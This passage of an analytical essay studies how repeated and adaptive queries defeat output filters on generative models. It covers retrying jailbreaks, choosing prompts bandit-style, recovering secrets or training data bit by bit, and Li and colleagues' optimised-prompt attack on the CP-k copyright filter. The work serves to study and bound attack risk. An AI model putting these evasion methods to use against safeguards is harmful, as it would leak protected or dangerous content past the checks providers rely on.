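Li and colleagues' theorem applies to neither sequence, because neither has a positive lower bound. Their condition is sufficient for near-certain success, but the second sequence shows that it isn't necessary. Whether success becomes near-certain depends on S, the sum of all the p_t so far. Because 1 − p is never larger than e^(−p), the probability that every query so far has failed is at most e^(−S). If S grows without limit, as it does for 1/t, success becomes virtually certain. If S stays finite and no single query is certain to succeed, some chance of permanent failure remains. This is the case for 1/t²,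 where S stays below 0.65.

An attacker's chance of success per query can fall like this if they use their best prompts first, or if the provider tightens its filter whenever suspicious requests pile up. Useless prompts are less of a problem, because the attacker can pick a prompt at random for every query. Suppose one of ten prompts works 1% of the time, the other nine never work, and the attacker doesn't know which is which. Picking at random gives each query a 0.1% chance of success, however many have already failed. This restores a positive lower bound, but the attacker needs 4,603 queries instead of 459 for a 99% chance of at least one success.

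Nothing helps if every prompt has a chance of exactly zero. In Vyas and colleagues' example with the two poems, the combined model never recites either one, so a trillion queries achieve as little as one. Li and colleagues also note that their attack can fail with an ordinary prompt, because such a prompt may leave no positive probability of a copy once the filter has done its work. In one of their two image collections, the original captions of the protected pictures led to no copies at all when the filter accepted 10% or 30% of the drafts, and sessions of 500 queries didn't produce any either. When the filter accepted half the drafts, 0.04% of the accepted pictures were copies, and 14.64% of the 500-query sessions succeeded. (A measured rate of 0.00% can still hide a small positive chance, which a much longer session might bring out.)

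### New random draws

Repeating a query doesn't help an attacker if the model either always leaks or never does, and the same can be true of individual targets. Suppose a protection always fails for 1% of protected works and never for the other 99%, and nobody knows which group the target is in. Averaged over all the works the attacker might have wanted, each query has a 1% chance of success, including the 200th. But if the first query is unsuccessful, the work is in the 99% and every later query will be unsuccessful too, so the session risk stays at 1%.

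Li and colleagues warn against this misreading of their theorem in the supplement to their paper. A positive lower bound on each query's overall chance isn't enough, because the bound has to hold given everything that happened before. (Their counterexample sets the chance after earlier failures to zero at every step, including the first, which contradicts the first query's positive overall chance because no failures precede it. The argument works if the zeros start at the second query, as in the example above.) A bound on the overall, or average, chance is therefore more useful to the defender than to the attacker. If each query's overall chance is at most u, the session risk is at most T · u. If each query's overall chance is at least b, the attacker is guaranteed only a session risk of at least b, which a single query already guarantees.

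An attacker who will accept any protected work can get around the problem by trying a different one each time. If the attacker picks 459 works at random from a large collection, there is a 99% chance that the protection fails for at least one of them. The randomness comes from the choice of work, even though the outcome for each work is fixed.

Real systems are often in between, with some targets easier than others, so the session risk for a typical target grows more slowly than the average success rate suggests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this variation by giving each harmful request its own fixed success rate. It also assumes that every attempt draws a new attacker prompt, model answer and judge verdict, so attempts on the same request are independent.

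An attacker can often get a new draw by sending the same prompt again, because the model samples its replies. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), models that had refused a harmful request sometimes answered it when the researchers resent it unchanged. The models ran at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer. With greedy decoding, or with a cache that returns the stored answer to a repeated prompt, the second reply would have been another refusal, and an attacker would have to change the wording to get a different answer.

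A filter can also add randomness, and this may weaken it. If a filter misses 1% of forbidden answers and decides at random each time, the same forbidden answer has a 99% chance of getting through at least once in 459 tries. If the filter's decision about each answer is fixed, an answer it has blocked once stays blocked, and the attacker must get the model to produce a different forbidden answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that designers should avoid randomness where possible in defences meant to withstand attackers who know the model's internals. They also provide evidence that making a defence deterministic makes its robustness easier to evaluate, without making a truly robust defence less effective.

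That advice applies only partly to generative models, which usually need random sampling to give varied answers. With a random model, a fixed filter only ensures that an answer it has blocked once will be blocked again. If the forbidden output has a million versions and the filter misses 1% of them, ten thousand versions can still get through, and the model may produce one of them on any query.

### Freedom to keep asking

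The floor also assumes that the attacker can send all T queries. Suppose each query has a 1% chance of success, and the provider closes the account after each failed query with probability 20%. Of 1,000 queries, on average 10 succeed, 198 fail and get the account closed, and 792 fail but leave it open. The attacker therefore succeeds before the account is closed in 10 of 208 cases, or 4.8%. Planning a session of 459 queries doesn't raise this figure, because most accounts last for fewer than five queries.

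With account closures, the chance of success after a run of failures is no longer always at least 1%, as the proof requires, because the run may have ended with a closed account. If the attacker can open new accounts without limit, the chance is again at least 1%. Reaching a 99% chance of success then takes up to 94 accounts, which allow about 450 queries in total, nearly the same number as without closures. The main effect of closures is that the attacker must open more accounts, which may be a serious obstacle if each one requires a verified identity, but a trivial one if it requires only an email address.

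If a hard limit allows at most ten queries in the whole session and b = 1%, the attacker can be sure of only a 9.6% chance of success. If u = 1% has been proven, the same limit also keeps the session risk from exceeding 9.6%. With a limit of ten queries per account, an attacker with fifty accounts can make 500 queries, so neither 9.6% figure applies.

### Recognising a success

A novice who has collected 459 recipes, each with a 1% chance of being right, may be able to act on only one. Picking it at random gives a 1% chance of success, the same as after a single query. Hayes and colleagues compare n answers to an "anonymity set", a group of n items that can conceal the true training example.

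The rarer a success is, the fewer mistakes a check can make before it becomes useless. Suppose a checking program flags every right answer but also flags 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers with a 1% success rate, it flags about 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones, so a flagged answer is right about one time in six. If the success rate is 10⁻⁶, only about one flagged answer in 50,000 is right. More queries don't improve these odds, because they add right answers and false alarms in the same proportion. This problem hinders the novice with the recipes, but not someone who wants a password and can try each candidate.

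Li and colleagues' attacker uses a scoring function to pick out a copy. Cohen objects that such an attacker must already have the protected work to compare the pictures with it, and so could just ask a model to repeat it. He accepts that this flaw doesn't affect the experiments, because the prompts were only a few words long and contained nothing that copyright protects.

Researchers who measure attacks also have difficulty recognizing a success. When *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* counted every answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success, repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed for 100% of the harmful goals. The rate fell to 50% when Qwen3, a language model, judged the answers, and to 42% in an informal manual review. Repetition gives a judge more chances to make such errors. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless or incoherent answers, independently each time,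 it has a 99% chance of passing at least one answer out of 459, even if none of them is harmful. The paper does not determine how many of its additional successes were incoherent answers that the judge wrongly passed, though its lower figures suggest that some of the successes were real.

Some harms don't depend on anyone recognizing the copy. For example, a company that publishes all 459 generated pictures on its website also publishes the copy among them, even if nobody there has ever seen the original.

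### One success that is enough and can't be undone

The session risk is the same whether a session has one success or fifty. That is appropriate for a leaked password or a set of working instructions, but some attackers need more than one success. Suppose an attacker wants ten different forbidden pictures, and each query yields a new one with probability 1%. The relevant risk is then the chance of getting at least ten. After 459 queries, that chance is only about 2%, and the attacker has 4.6 pictures on average, even though the chance of at least one is 99%.

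For other harms, the number of successes matters more than whether there are any. If a shop's chatbot quotes a wrong price in 1% of its answers and the shop refunds the difference, its losses grow in proportion to the number of answers. Over 459 answers, the shop is almost certain to quote at least one wrong price and should expect to quote four or five, but one refund is not a reason to shut down the chatbot. If a single wrong price could bankrupt the shop, the probability of at least one would matter more than the expected number.

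The floor also treats a success as permanent. If a bank can cancel a leaked card number within an hour, the attacker has only that hour to use it, so the harm depends on how quickly somebody notices the leak. A provider that reviews answers before releasing them can block a harmful one before the attacker sees it. But nobody can take back instructions for a weapon once they have reached someone who can use them.

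An attacker can also do harm without a success in the sense used here, by piecing together a secret from many answers, none of which contains it. A low probability of forbidden output in each answer doesn't prevent this.

### The same sum over many honest users

Everything so far has concerned one attacker's session, but a provider also has to answer for the total across all its users. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a forbidden output by accident, independently of the others. A user who sends 10,000 queries runs a risk of one in 100,000, which most people would accept. If the service answers 1.2 billion queries, the expected number of forbidden outputs is 1.2, and the chance of at least one is

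1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,200,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1.2) ≈ 70%.

This can happen without any user retrying a prompt or noticing the result, because different people send different prompts and each answer is a new draw. Even if some users run higher risks than others, the chance of at least one event is about 70% or higher, as long as the draws are independent and the average risk per answer is 10⁻⁹. If failures cluster, for example because a faulty update affects thousands of users on the same day, the expected number of events can still be 1.2 while the chance of at least one is lower.

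A provider that wants at most a 1% chance of any forbidden output over 1.2 billion queries can guarantee this with a u of about 8 × 10⁻¹². That is stricter than the 10⁻¹⁰ at which Emde and colleagues' medical system already rejected many correct answers. The requirement depends on the harm the provider wants to prevent. If one copied picture leads to one modest claim for damages, the expected number of copies is the better measure, and the provider may be able to afford 1.2 copies. If one leaked recipe could cause a disaster, the relevant T is the total number of queries from all users.

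Even if a guarantee covers everything one user does, the provider must still add up the risk across users. Cohen proposes a copyright guarantee that limits the risk of a user's whole interaction with a model, provided the user is careful. He suggests that a bestselling novelist might tolerate a risk of 10⁻⁹, and someone writing a wedding toast 10%. If seven wedding guests each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would copy somebody's work would be about 52%.

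## What an attacker gains by choosing each query after seeing the earlier answers

Honest users write their prompts without seeing one another's answers, but a single attacker can read every answer before writing the next prompt. If a guarantee limits the chance of success to at most u for every prompt, whatever the history, the risk over a session of T prompts is at most 1 − (1 − u)^T for both kinds of user. But many guarantees are weaker, and even under one this strong, an attacker who starts with poor prompts can improve them. How much an attacker gains by adapting depends on what they can learn from failed answers.

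### When there is nothing to learn

Suppose a system answers every unsuccessful prompt with an identical refusal. An attacker has two prompts, A and B, and decides to send A until it has failed 50 times and then switch to B. The attacker could have written down this plan before seeing any answers, as 50 copies of A followed by copies of B, because every answer before the first success is the same refusal.

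Any strategy can be replaced by a fixed list of prompts with exactly the same chance of at least one success. After t failures, the only possible history is t refusals, so the strategy leads to one particular next prompt. Putting these prompts in order gives the list, and its chance of success is the same because nothing after the first success matters. An attacker who picks prompts at random could make all the random choices before the session starts, which again gives a list.

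A proof that covers every fixed list of T prompts also covers an adaptive attacker who sees only identical refusals. This helps a defender because fixed lists are much easier to analyse.

In practice, failed answers usually differ. A failed attempt to copy a picture still produces a picture, which may be closer to the target or further from it. Refusals can also reveal something, as *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) points out for chatbots that hold confidential company data. If the attacker can distinguish two kinds of failure, there are two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts and so on, and the strategy becomes a branching tree that no single list of prompts can replace.

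### Finding the best prompt

Suppose an attacker has ten prompts and 200 queries. Nine of the prompts succeed 0.1% of the time and one succeeds 5% of the time, but the attacker doesn't know which one is best. If the attacker picks a prompt at random for each query, each query has a 0.59% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success is 69%. Sending the best prompt every time would raise that chance to 99.996%.

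If all refusals are identical, the attacker can't get much beyond a 69% success rate. The best list succeeds 70% of the time, and by the argument above, no adaptive strategy can do better. That list gives each prompt 20 tries, because each further try of the same prompt adds less than the one before.

Now suppose the attacker can also recognise near misses, and that half of the good prompt's failures come close to the target, compared with 5% of the other prompts' failures. The attacker tries each prompt ten times and uses the remaining 100 queries on the one with the most near misses. This plan succeeds more than 97% of the time because the good prompt produces about ten near misses for every success, so the attacker can usually identify it before it has succeeded.

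Statisticians call this a bandit problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs and must split a limited number of plays between trying out machines and using the one that looks best. Li and colleagues treat the choice of prompts this way, with each candidate prompt as a machine and the similarity score of the resulting picture as its payoff.

Their attacker wants one picture whose score passes a threshold, whereas a gambler usually wants the largest total winnings. Suppose the threshold is 0.80. Pictures from prompt A score 0.60 on average with a standard deviation of 0.02, and pictures from prompt B score 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A has the better average, but the threshold is ten standard deviations above it, so A will practically never succeed. The threshold is only two standard deviations above B's average, so B succeeds about 2.3% of the time if the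 scores follow a bell curve.

Li and colleagues propose two rules for this aim. Both start by trying every prompt a few times and then occasionally try a random one. Otherwise, one rule picks the prompt with the highest single score so far. The other fits a bell curve to each prompt's scores and picks the prompt with the highest estimated chance of passing the threshold. The bell curve may estimate this chance poorly if a model has memorized a picture, because the copies' scores could form a separate cluster far above the rest.

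In the experiments, these rules made the results more consistent across target pictures, especially when the filter accepted few drafts. This is a more modest finding than a higher success rate would be. The attacker chose from only three candidate prompts, which probably left little room for improvement.

The earlier warning about average bounds applies even if the attacker doesn't know at first which prompt is best, because the system's failed answers can reveal it. In this example, an average risk of 0.59% per query would suggest a session risk of at most 29.5% for 50 queries, but an attacker who has identified the best prompt succeeds within 50 queries 92% of the time.

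### Learning a secret that stays the same

Some protections depend on a random choice that the developer makes once and keeps hidden. Suppose a chatbot's developer randomly picks a secret number between 0 and 1,048,575, which gives 2^20 possibilities. A prompt that contains the right number unlocks the forbidden output, and the chatbot refuses any other prompt. Any fixed prompt has at most a 2^-20 chance of success, or about one in a million, over the developer's random choice.

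Twenty different guesses have a 0.002% chance of including the secret number. An attacker who adapts has the same chance if all refusals are identical. But if each refusal reveals whether the guess was too high or too low, the attacker can start in the middle and halve the remaining range with each guess. After 19 failures, only one number is left, or in one case two. Twenty queries therefore find the secret with probability 1 − 2^-20, which is practically certain.

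The T · u bound on the session risk doesn't apply to this attack. It requires each query's chance of success to stay within u when averaged over all the ways the session might go. The developer has shown this only for prompts that are independent of the secret, but the attacker's second guess depends on the first refusal, which depends on the secret. Before the session starts, the chance that the first guess will be the one that succeeds is 2^-20. This chance doubles with each later guess, reaching 1/2 for the twentieth.

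A weaker bound does survive. With two kinds of refusal, the attacker's tree contains at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(T−1) = 2^T − 1 prompts. If the secret settles whether a prompt works, and each prompt works for at most a fraction u of the possible secrets, then

session risk ≤ (2^T − 1) · u.

For u = 2^-20 and T = 20, this gives 1 − 2^-20, exactly what the halving attack achieves. An informative query can double the attacker's chance of success, rather than only adding u to it as a blind query does.

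Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, use a similar count to find the minimum number of queries an attacker needs. The secret is the data used to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes. The attacker asks for the classes of chosen inputs and must then find small changes to other inputs that make the classifier get them wrong. There are 2^q possible sequences of q yes/no answers, so a deterministic attacker can end up with at most 2^q different final attacks. If no single attack works against more than a fraction p of the classifiers that could have resulted from training, the attacker's chance of success is at most 2^q · p. If p is 1/2^20, for example, certain success requires at least 20 answers, even with unlimited computing power.

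The lower bound on queries is more encouraging for defenders whose secret has many independent parts. Głuch and Urbanke study a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every input the class of the closest training example. For an artificial task in two dimensions, they prove that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. An attacker who has mapped one region learns little about distant ones, so has to map those too.

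In the example with the secret number, the developer could also pick a new number for every query. The attacker would then learn nothing about the next number from a reply of "too high", and would again have a 0.002% chance of success in twenty queries. Picking a new number helps here because each guess has only a one-in-a-million chance of being right, whereas the random filter described earlier gave a forbidden answer a new 1% chance of getting through on every try.

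### Two formal cases of reused randomness

Researchers have studied this problem closely for cardinality sketches, which are small summaries used to estimate how many different items a set contains, such as the number of different visitors to a website. In the simplest version, the system picks k items at random from all possible items and records which of them are in the set. If the set contains 30 of 100 sampled items, it probably contains about 30% of all possible items. The system uses the same sample for every set so that it can merge the summaries later.

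If someone chooses a set without knowing the sample, the probability of a badly wrong estimate shrinks exponentially as k grows, so the system can answer exponentially many such queries. In *One Attack to Rule Them All*, Edith Cohen, Nelson and colleagues (2024) prove that about k² adaptive queries, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, are enough to defeat the most common kinds of sketch. About k⁴ are enough for any sketch whose summaries can be merged.

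The attacker needs only one-bit answers, "small" or "large". It sends random sets and, whenever the answer is "large", gives a point to each item in the set. An item in the hidden sample makes "large" slightly more likely, so the sampled items gradually collect more points than the rest. The attacker adds the high scorers to every later set. Once a set includes most of the hidden sample, the system answers "large" even if the set contains little else. By the end, the system has answered a constant fraction of the queries wrongly.

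The k² arises because one of k sampled items shifts the probability of "large" by roughly 1/k, and it takes about k² answers to distinguish a shift of that size from chance. With k = 1,000, that means millions of queries, far fewer than a number exponential in k.

The proof assumes that the attacker can submit arbitrary sets, that the system uses the same random map for all of them, and that there are many more possible items than k. Under these conditions, the attack works even if the system knows the attacker's method and adapts its answers. Systems that keep k independent sketches can safely answer about k² adaptive queries, so the attack is close to the best possible. Edith Cohen and colleagues note that a single running count that can only increase is much easier to protect.

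The second case is a defence that Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) proposed in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* to stop attackers from finding tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. They train many small classifiers, each of which separates the image classes into two random groups. One might learn to tell cats, trucks and frogs from everything else. Each class then has its own pattern of yes/no answers across the small classifiers. The system compares the answers for a new image with these patterns and returns the closest match, or no label if nothing is close enough. The developer draws the random groupings only once and keeps them secret.

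The theorem limits an attacker's chance of success if the attacker chooses all queries before seeing any answers. It also assumes, without proof, that no permitted change to an image fools nearly all of the possible small classifiers. Tests on CIFAR-10 supported this assumption for most pairs of classes, but many images were vulnerable to changes meant to get them labeled "frog".

The proof depends on the restriction on queries. A single small classifier can affect the final label only if the image is at the border between a label and no label. Queries that don't depend on the secret rarely land there, so an attacker learns almost nothing about any one classifier from the answers. An attacker who sees the answers could use them to search for the border. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover a second round of queries that depends on the first. The defence held up well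 when they ran a standard attack with ten rounds, but that test covers only one attack and doesn't extend the theorem.

### Recovering a dataset bit by bit

In all these cases, the attacker uses failed answers to prepare for a success. An attacker may also be able to assemble the protected material from the failed answers themselves. Aloni Cohen proves that near access-freeness (NAF) allows this, even if a single k, however small, holds for every prompt.

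For any dataset of L bits and any k above zero, one can construct a k-near access-free model from which a user can recover the whole dataset with probability above 99%. The number of queries is at most polynomial in L and 1/k. The safe model in this construction only tosses fair coins, so it has had no access to any protected work.

For k below 1, each prompt in the construction is the number of a position in the dataset, and each answer is a single bit. Let β = 2^k − 1. The model gives the correct bit with probability (1 + β)/2 and the wrong one with probability (1 − β)/2. The safe model gives either bit with probability 1/2, so the model's probability of giving any answer is at most 1 + β = 2^k times the safe model's, which is the limit NAF sets.

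With k = 0.01, β is about 0.00696, and the model gives the correct bit 50.35% of the time. One answer is almost worthless, but the user can ask about the same position many times and take the majority. After n answers, the correct bit leads by nβ on average, while random fluctuations in the lead are only about √n. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such fluctuations, gives

Pr[the majority is wrong] ≤ e^(−nβ²/2).

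To bring this down to 10⁻⁵, the user needs

n = 2 · ln(10⁵) / β² ≈ 476,000

queries. By then the correct bit leads by about 3,300 on average, nearly five times the typical fluctuation of 690. If the dataset has 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text, the chance of any error is at most 1,000 · 10⁻⁵ = 1%. Recovering it all takes 476 million queries. (Aloni Cohen's proof has log(1/β) where this calculation has 1/β², but the theorem holds with either, because both are at most polynomial in 1/k.)

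A fixed list of prompts is enough for this attack, so the attacker gains mainly by remembering and combining the answers. Adapting still saves queries, because the attacker can stop as soon as one bit value leads the other by 828 instead of always asking 476,000 times. The chance of error stays below 10⁻⁵, but the average number of queries per bit falls to about 119,000 because the lead often builds up early.

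The number of queries depends heavily on k. For a megabyte of text, which is 8 million bits, the majority method takes almost 7 trillion queries at k = 0.01. At k = 1, β is 1 and every answer is correct, so 8 million queries are enough. For larger k, the model can return several correct bits in one answer. The coin-tossing model produces any given ten-bit string with probability 2^-10, so at k = 10 NAF permits an answer of ten correct bits. The megabyte then takes 800,000 queries, or about nine days at one query a second.

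No answer in this attack is a copy of anything. If "forbidden output" means a copy of a work, each query has zero chance of success, and the session risk is also zero. A provider who checked the answers one by one would find only short strings of bits, even though the user ended up with the complete dataset. Aloni Cohen's own definition of copyright protection therefore applies to what the user finally produces.

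The theorem shows that the definition of NAF allows the artificial model in the proof, but nobody would train such a model by accident. Aloni Cohen remarks that the construction can also work with more realistic answers, by hiding each bit in a slight bias in some property calculated from the text. For example, answers might have an even number of letters slightly more often than an odd number. An ordinary reader wouldn't notice, but a user who knew what to count could recover the data. That user needs no knowledge of the protected works, unlike someone who pastes a text into a prompt and asks the model to repeat it.

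### How many queries an attacker needs at the least

Information theory can bound such gradual leaks by measuring the attacker's uncertainty in bits. A secret that is equally likely to be any of K values has log2 K bits of uncertainty. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* observes that if a secret has H bits and each answer reduces the attacker's uncertainty by at most ℓ bits on average, full recovery takes at least H/ℓ queries. At 0.05 bits per answer, a 20-bit secret requires at least 400 queries.

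Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a version that allows for mistakes. If the attacker must pick out the right one of K equally likely secrets with an error probability of at most ε, the number of queries N satisfies

N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log2 K − 1) / I,

where I is the most information that one answer can give. For this to cover adaptive attackers, the limit I has to hold for every prompt and after any earlier answers. A yes/no answer never carries more than one bit. With 2^20 possible secrets and a permitted error of 1%, the formula therefore gives at least 19 yes/no queries, and the halving method with yes/no questions takes 20.

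The formula also shows how efficient the attack on the biased coin is. At k = 0.01, each answer carries about 0.000035 bits, so any method needs at least 28 million queries to recover 1,000 random bits with a 1% chance of error. The majority method needs 476 million, and stopping early reduces this to about 119 million on average. A better method could reduce this further, but by no more than a factor of about four.

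If a model satisfies NAF with a fixed k, each answer can reveal at most k bits, on average, about a work that the safe model has never seen. If the work contains 1,000 bits that nobody could guess from elsewhere, an attacker needs at least 99 queries at k = 10, and nearly 100,000 at k = 0.01, to recover it with 99% reliability. A fixed k therefore gives some protection over a session, but much less than the tiny probability of a complete copy in one answer would suggest.

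Kaneko and Baldwin's main formula is simpler and requires at least log2(1/ε)/I queries. This can't be right in general, because if a system truthfully answers a yes/no question, I is one bit and one query settles the question with no error. The formula would require seven queries for ε = 1%. The version with log2 K doesn't have this problem. For weak, noisy leaks, it is still plausible that the number of queries needed is inversely proportional to the information in each answer.

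Experiments on seven language models tested attacks that tried to extract hidden instructions, obtain harmful answers or recover deleted training text. When attacks adapted to the model's responses, doubling the estimated information per query roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks that only sent paraphrases of prepared prompts needed far more queries and showed no such relationship.

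The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adapting, however, because the adaptive attacks also used different search methods. The information figures are also estimates from another neural network. Still, the differences between types of output were large. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they could also see the token probabilities, and a few dozen with the model's written reasoning.

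A limit on the average leak has the same weakness as the average version of NAF, because a model can satisfy it and still occasionally print a complete copy.

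## A worked case: repeated queries against copyright protection for image models

The model that leaks its training data through biased coin tosses exists only in a proof. In 2024, Li and colleagues published the first direct test of repeated queries against near access-freeness (NAF) on trained image generators. They attacked CP-k, the filter that rejects a draft if its probability is too far above what a model without access to the protected work would assign it.

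### The experiment

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available image generator, meaning they trained it further on a small collection of captioned pictures. They did this with two collections, one of 833 Pokémon pictures and the other, LAION-mi, of general pictures from the web. Neither overlaps with Stable Diffusion's original training data.

In each collection, five pictures stood in for copyrighted works, one at a time. For each picture, the team split the collection in half, added copies of the picture to one half until they made up 1% of that half, and fine-tuned a model on each half. The 1% came to about four copies in the Pokémon collection and about 50 in LAION-mi, whose halves contain 5,000 pictures each. All the copies went into the same half, so the model fine-tuned on the other half could serve as the safe model.

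For each draft, the main model picks one of the two fine-tuned models at random and returns a picture from it, so half the drafts come from the safe model even if the prompt is the protected picture's caption. Li and colleagues consider this strict protection. They decided against a main model trained on the whole collection because it would copy so often that finding a usable threshold would be extremely inefficient.

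If the model that saw the protected picture is 1,000 times as likely as the safe model to produce a given draft, the main model is about 500 times as likely as the safe model to produce it. CP-k checks this second ratio. If both fine-tuned models are equally likely to produce the draft, the ratio is 1. The experiment accepted a fixed share of the drafts for each prompt, such as the 5% with the lowest ratios.

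The team used SSCD, a program that scores how similar two images are, to decide what counted as a copy. The scores of copies differed a lot between protected pictures, so the team set each picture's threshold at the median score of the unfiltered drafts for its caption. About half of those drafts should therefore count as copies, and the measured shares were 47.00% for Pokémon and 49.64% for LAION-mi. This makes the threshold a way to compare attacks, not a legal judgement. Five graduate students also reviewed filtered pictures for one protected work from each collection. They judged 0.6% and 0.4% of the pictures from single caption queries to be infringing, compared with 83.0% and 42.4% of those selected by an attack that repeated its queries and switched between several prompts.

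The simplest of the several kinds of prompt was the protected picture's original caption. The most effective were short strings of words that the team had optimised, with full access to both models, so that copies would pass the filter. An outside attacker wouldn't normally have that access, but anyone can reuse such a prompt once it exists. Some prompts also worked on another model. On selected Pokémon pictures, prompts optimised on version 1.4 produced copies in 9.07% of accepted pictures from a fine-tuned version 1.5, compared with 2.13% for the captions.

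### The results

Each session had 100 queries for Pokémon and 500 for LAION-mi. The last column of the table is calculated here, not taken from the paper. It applies the formula 1 − (1 − p)^T to the measured rate per query, as if all five pictures had the same rate.

| Collection and acceptance rate | Prompt | Copies per query | Successful sessions | Prediction for equal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
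| Pokémon, 5% | Caption | 0.40% | 13.64% | 33% |
| Pokémon, 5% | Optimised | 8.52% | 77.36% | over 99.9% |
| Pokémon, 15% | Caption | 3.28% | 40.16% | 96% |
| Pokémon, 15% | Optimised | 10.00% | 91.36% | over 99.9% |
| LAION-mi, 10% | Caption | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| LAION-mi, 10% | Optimised | 2.64% | 56.12% | over 99.9% |
| LAION-mi, 30% | Caption | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0% |
| LAION-mi, 30% | Optimised | 4.16% | 73.32% | over 99.9% |
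| LAION-mi, 50% | Caption | 0.04% | 14.64% | 18% |
| LAION-mi, 50% | Optimised | 7.00% | 95.92% | over 99.9% |

Repetition helps the attacker wherever the success rate per query is above zero. With the Pokémon captions at 5% acceptance, a session succeeded 34 times as often as a single query. With the optimised prompts, a session succeeded about nine times as often, but the rate per query was already much higher.

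The optimised prompts have this higher rate because the filter catches a smaller share of their copies. Without the filter, they produce far fewer copies than the captions do. For each kind of prompt, the filter accepts 5,000 of every 100,000 Pokémon drafts. With the captions, 47,000 of the drafts are copies and only 20 of these pass, or one in 2,350. With the optimised prompts, 12,880 are copies and 426 pass. The filter accepts 3.3% of these copies and 5.3% of the other drafts, so it barely distinguishes between them. Although it discards 95% of the drafts, it lowers the share of copies only from 12.88% to 8.52%.

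### Why the sessions fell short of the formula

Over 100 independent queries, a per-query rate of 0.40% would give a session risk of 33%, but the measured risk was 13.64%. For the optimised prompts, a rate of 8.52% would give a risk of over 99.9%, but the measured risk was 77.36%. The most likely explanation is that the five protected pictures had very different rates. This is an inference from the published averages, and the paper does not report it.

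Suppose all the copies behind the 0.40% came from one of the five pictures. Its rate would be 2% per query, and 86.7% of its sessions would succeed. No session on the other four would succeed, so the average would be 17.3%, much closer to the measured 13.64% than the 33% that equal rates would give. At 15% acceptance, the captions' average rate was 3.28%. If two pictures had rates of 8.2% and three had rates of zero, 40.0% of sessions would succeed, and the measured figure was 40.16%. For the optimised prompts at 5% acceptance, four pictures with rates of 10.65% and one with a rate of zero would give 80%, and the measured figure was 77.36%. Other mixtures would also fit these results, but equal rates wouldn't.

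When success rates differ between pictures, the average session risk is always lower than the formula predicts. For a picture with a rate of 8.2%, at least one of the first 50 queries succeeds about 99% of the time, so the next 50 add almost nothing to the risk.

Two further results support this explanation. The team repeated the Pokémon analysis with a different similarity threshold, halfway between the average scores of the copies and the other pictures. The optimised prompts' success rate per query rose from 8.52% to 11.48%, but their session success fell from 77.36% to 48.32%. If all the pictures had equal rates, a higher rate per query could not have lowered session success. On LAION-mi, the optimised prompts almost never succeeded against two of the five pictures at acceptance rates below 20%, even with 500 queries. Average session success therefore can't be much above 60% at those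 acceptance rates, and at 10% acceptance it was 56.12%.

However, a different kind of automatically generated prompt, with a rate of 0.08% on LAION-mi at 10% acceptance, had a measured session risk of 38.04%, higher than the 33% that equal rates would predict. Unequal rates would predict less than 33%. Chance can explain the difference. All the percentages in the paper's main results table are multiples of 0.04%, or one in 2,500, which suggests that each comes from 2,500 trials. The 0.08% would then be based on just two copies, so the true rate could easily be somewhat higher.

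The session figures also rest on less independent evidence than they might seem to. Li and colleagues generated 6,400 pictures for each prompt, and at 10% acceptance 640 of them pass the filter. Running 500 sessions of 500 queries for each picture would require 250,000 accepted pictures, so the sessions presumably reused the same 640. The figures show how quickly an attacker would find the copies in that pool, but they can't account for any copy outside it.

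### The captions that never worked

Every session with the LAION-mi captions failed at the two stricter acceptance rates, even though about half of the unfiltered drafts for these captions were copies. An attacker who had watched the unfiltered model might have expected to succeed easily. These failures show why the attacker needs a positive lower bound b.

With the same models and acceptance rates, the optimised prompts produced copies in 2.64% and 4.16% of queries. The zero rate was therefore specific to the captions. A provider who tested only captions, even in thousands of long sessions, would have concluded that the filter worked.

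At 50% acceptance, the filter had to accept half of the drafts. Because 49.64% of the captions' drafts were copies, there were barely enough non-copies to accept, and an occasional copy got through.

When the filter accepted 10% of pictures, only 640 per prompt passed, so the team would probably have missed a copying rate of one in 10,000. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of getting at least one copy in a session of 500 queries.

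### What the experiment says about CP-k

Aloni Cohen objects that the attacker must already have the protected picture, but he concedes that this doesn't undermine the measurements. He also makes a more technical objection to how Li and colleagues set the filter's threshold. In CP-k as Vyas and colleagues define it, the provider fixes the threshold k, and the acceptance rate depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues instead fixed the acceptance rate and let the threshold depend on the prompt. This could matter if, for example, 99% of the drafts for some prompt are copies with very high ratios. With a suitable fixed k, the filter would reject all the copies and keep drawing until it found one of the harmless 1%. With a fixed acceptance rate of 5%, it would accept the harmless 1% and fill the other 4% with copies, so four out of five accepted pictures would be copies.

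The experiment avoided this extreme case because half of the drafts came from the safe model, so there were nearly always enough harmless drafts to fill the quota. When the filter accepted a copy at 5% acceptance, it was because the copy had a lower ratio than most harmless drafts. The ratio therefore failed as a test for copying, at least on the optimised prompts.

The change of procedure also has some support from Vyas and colleagues, who invented CP-k. They suggest setting k to the median of the ratios, so that half of the drafts pass, or using another percentile to adjust the balance. Nikhil Vyas supplied the CP-k source code for the experiment, though this doesn't mean that he approved of how the team set its thresholds. If a provider calculates a percentile for each prompt in advance and keeps it fixed, the proof for CP-k applies with that prompt's threshold. Picking the lowest 5% of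 a batch of 6,400 drafts should be nearly equivalent. Cohen conjectures that the tested version satisfies NAF for some prompt-dependent k_x with high probability, but he didn't try to prove it.

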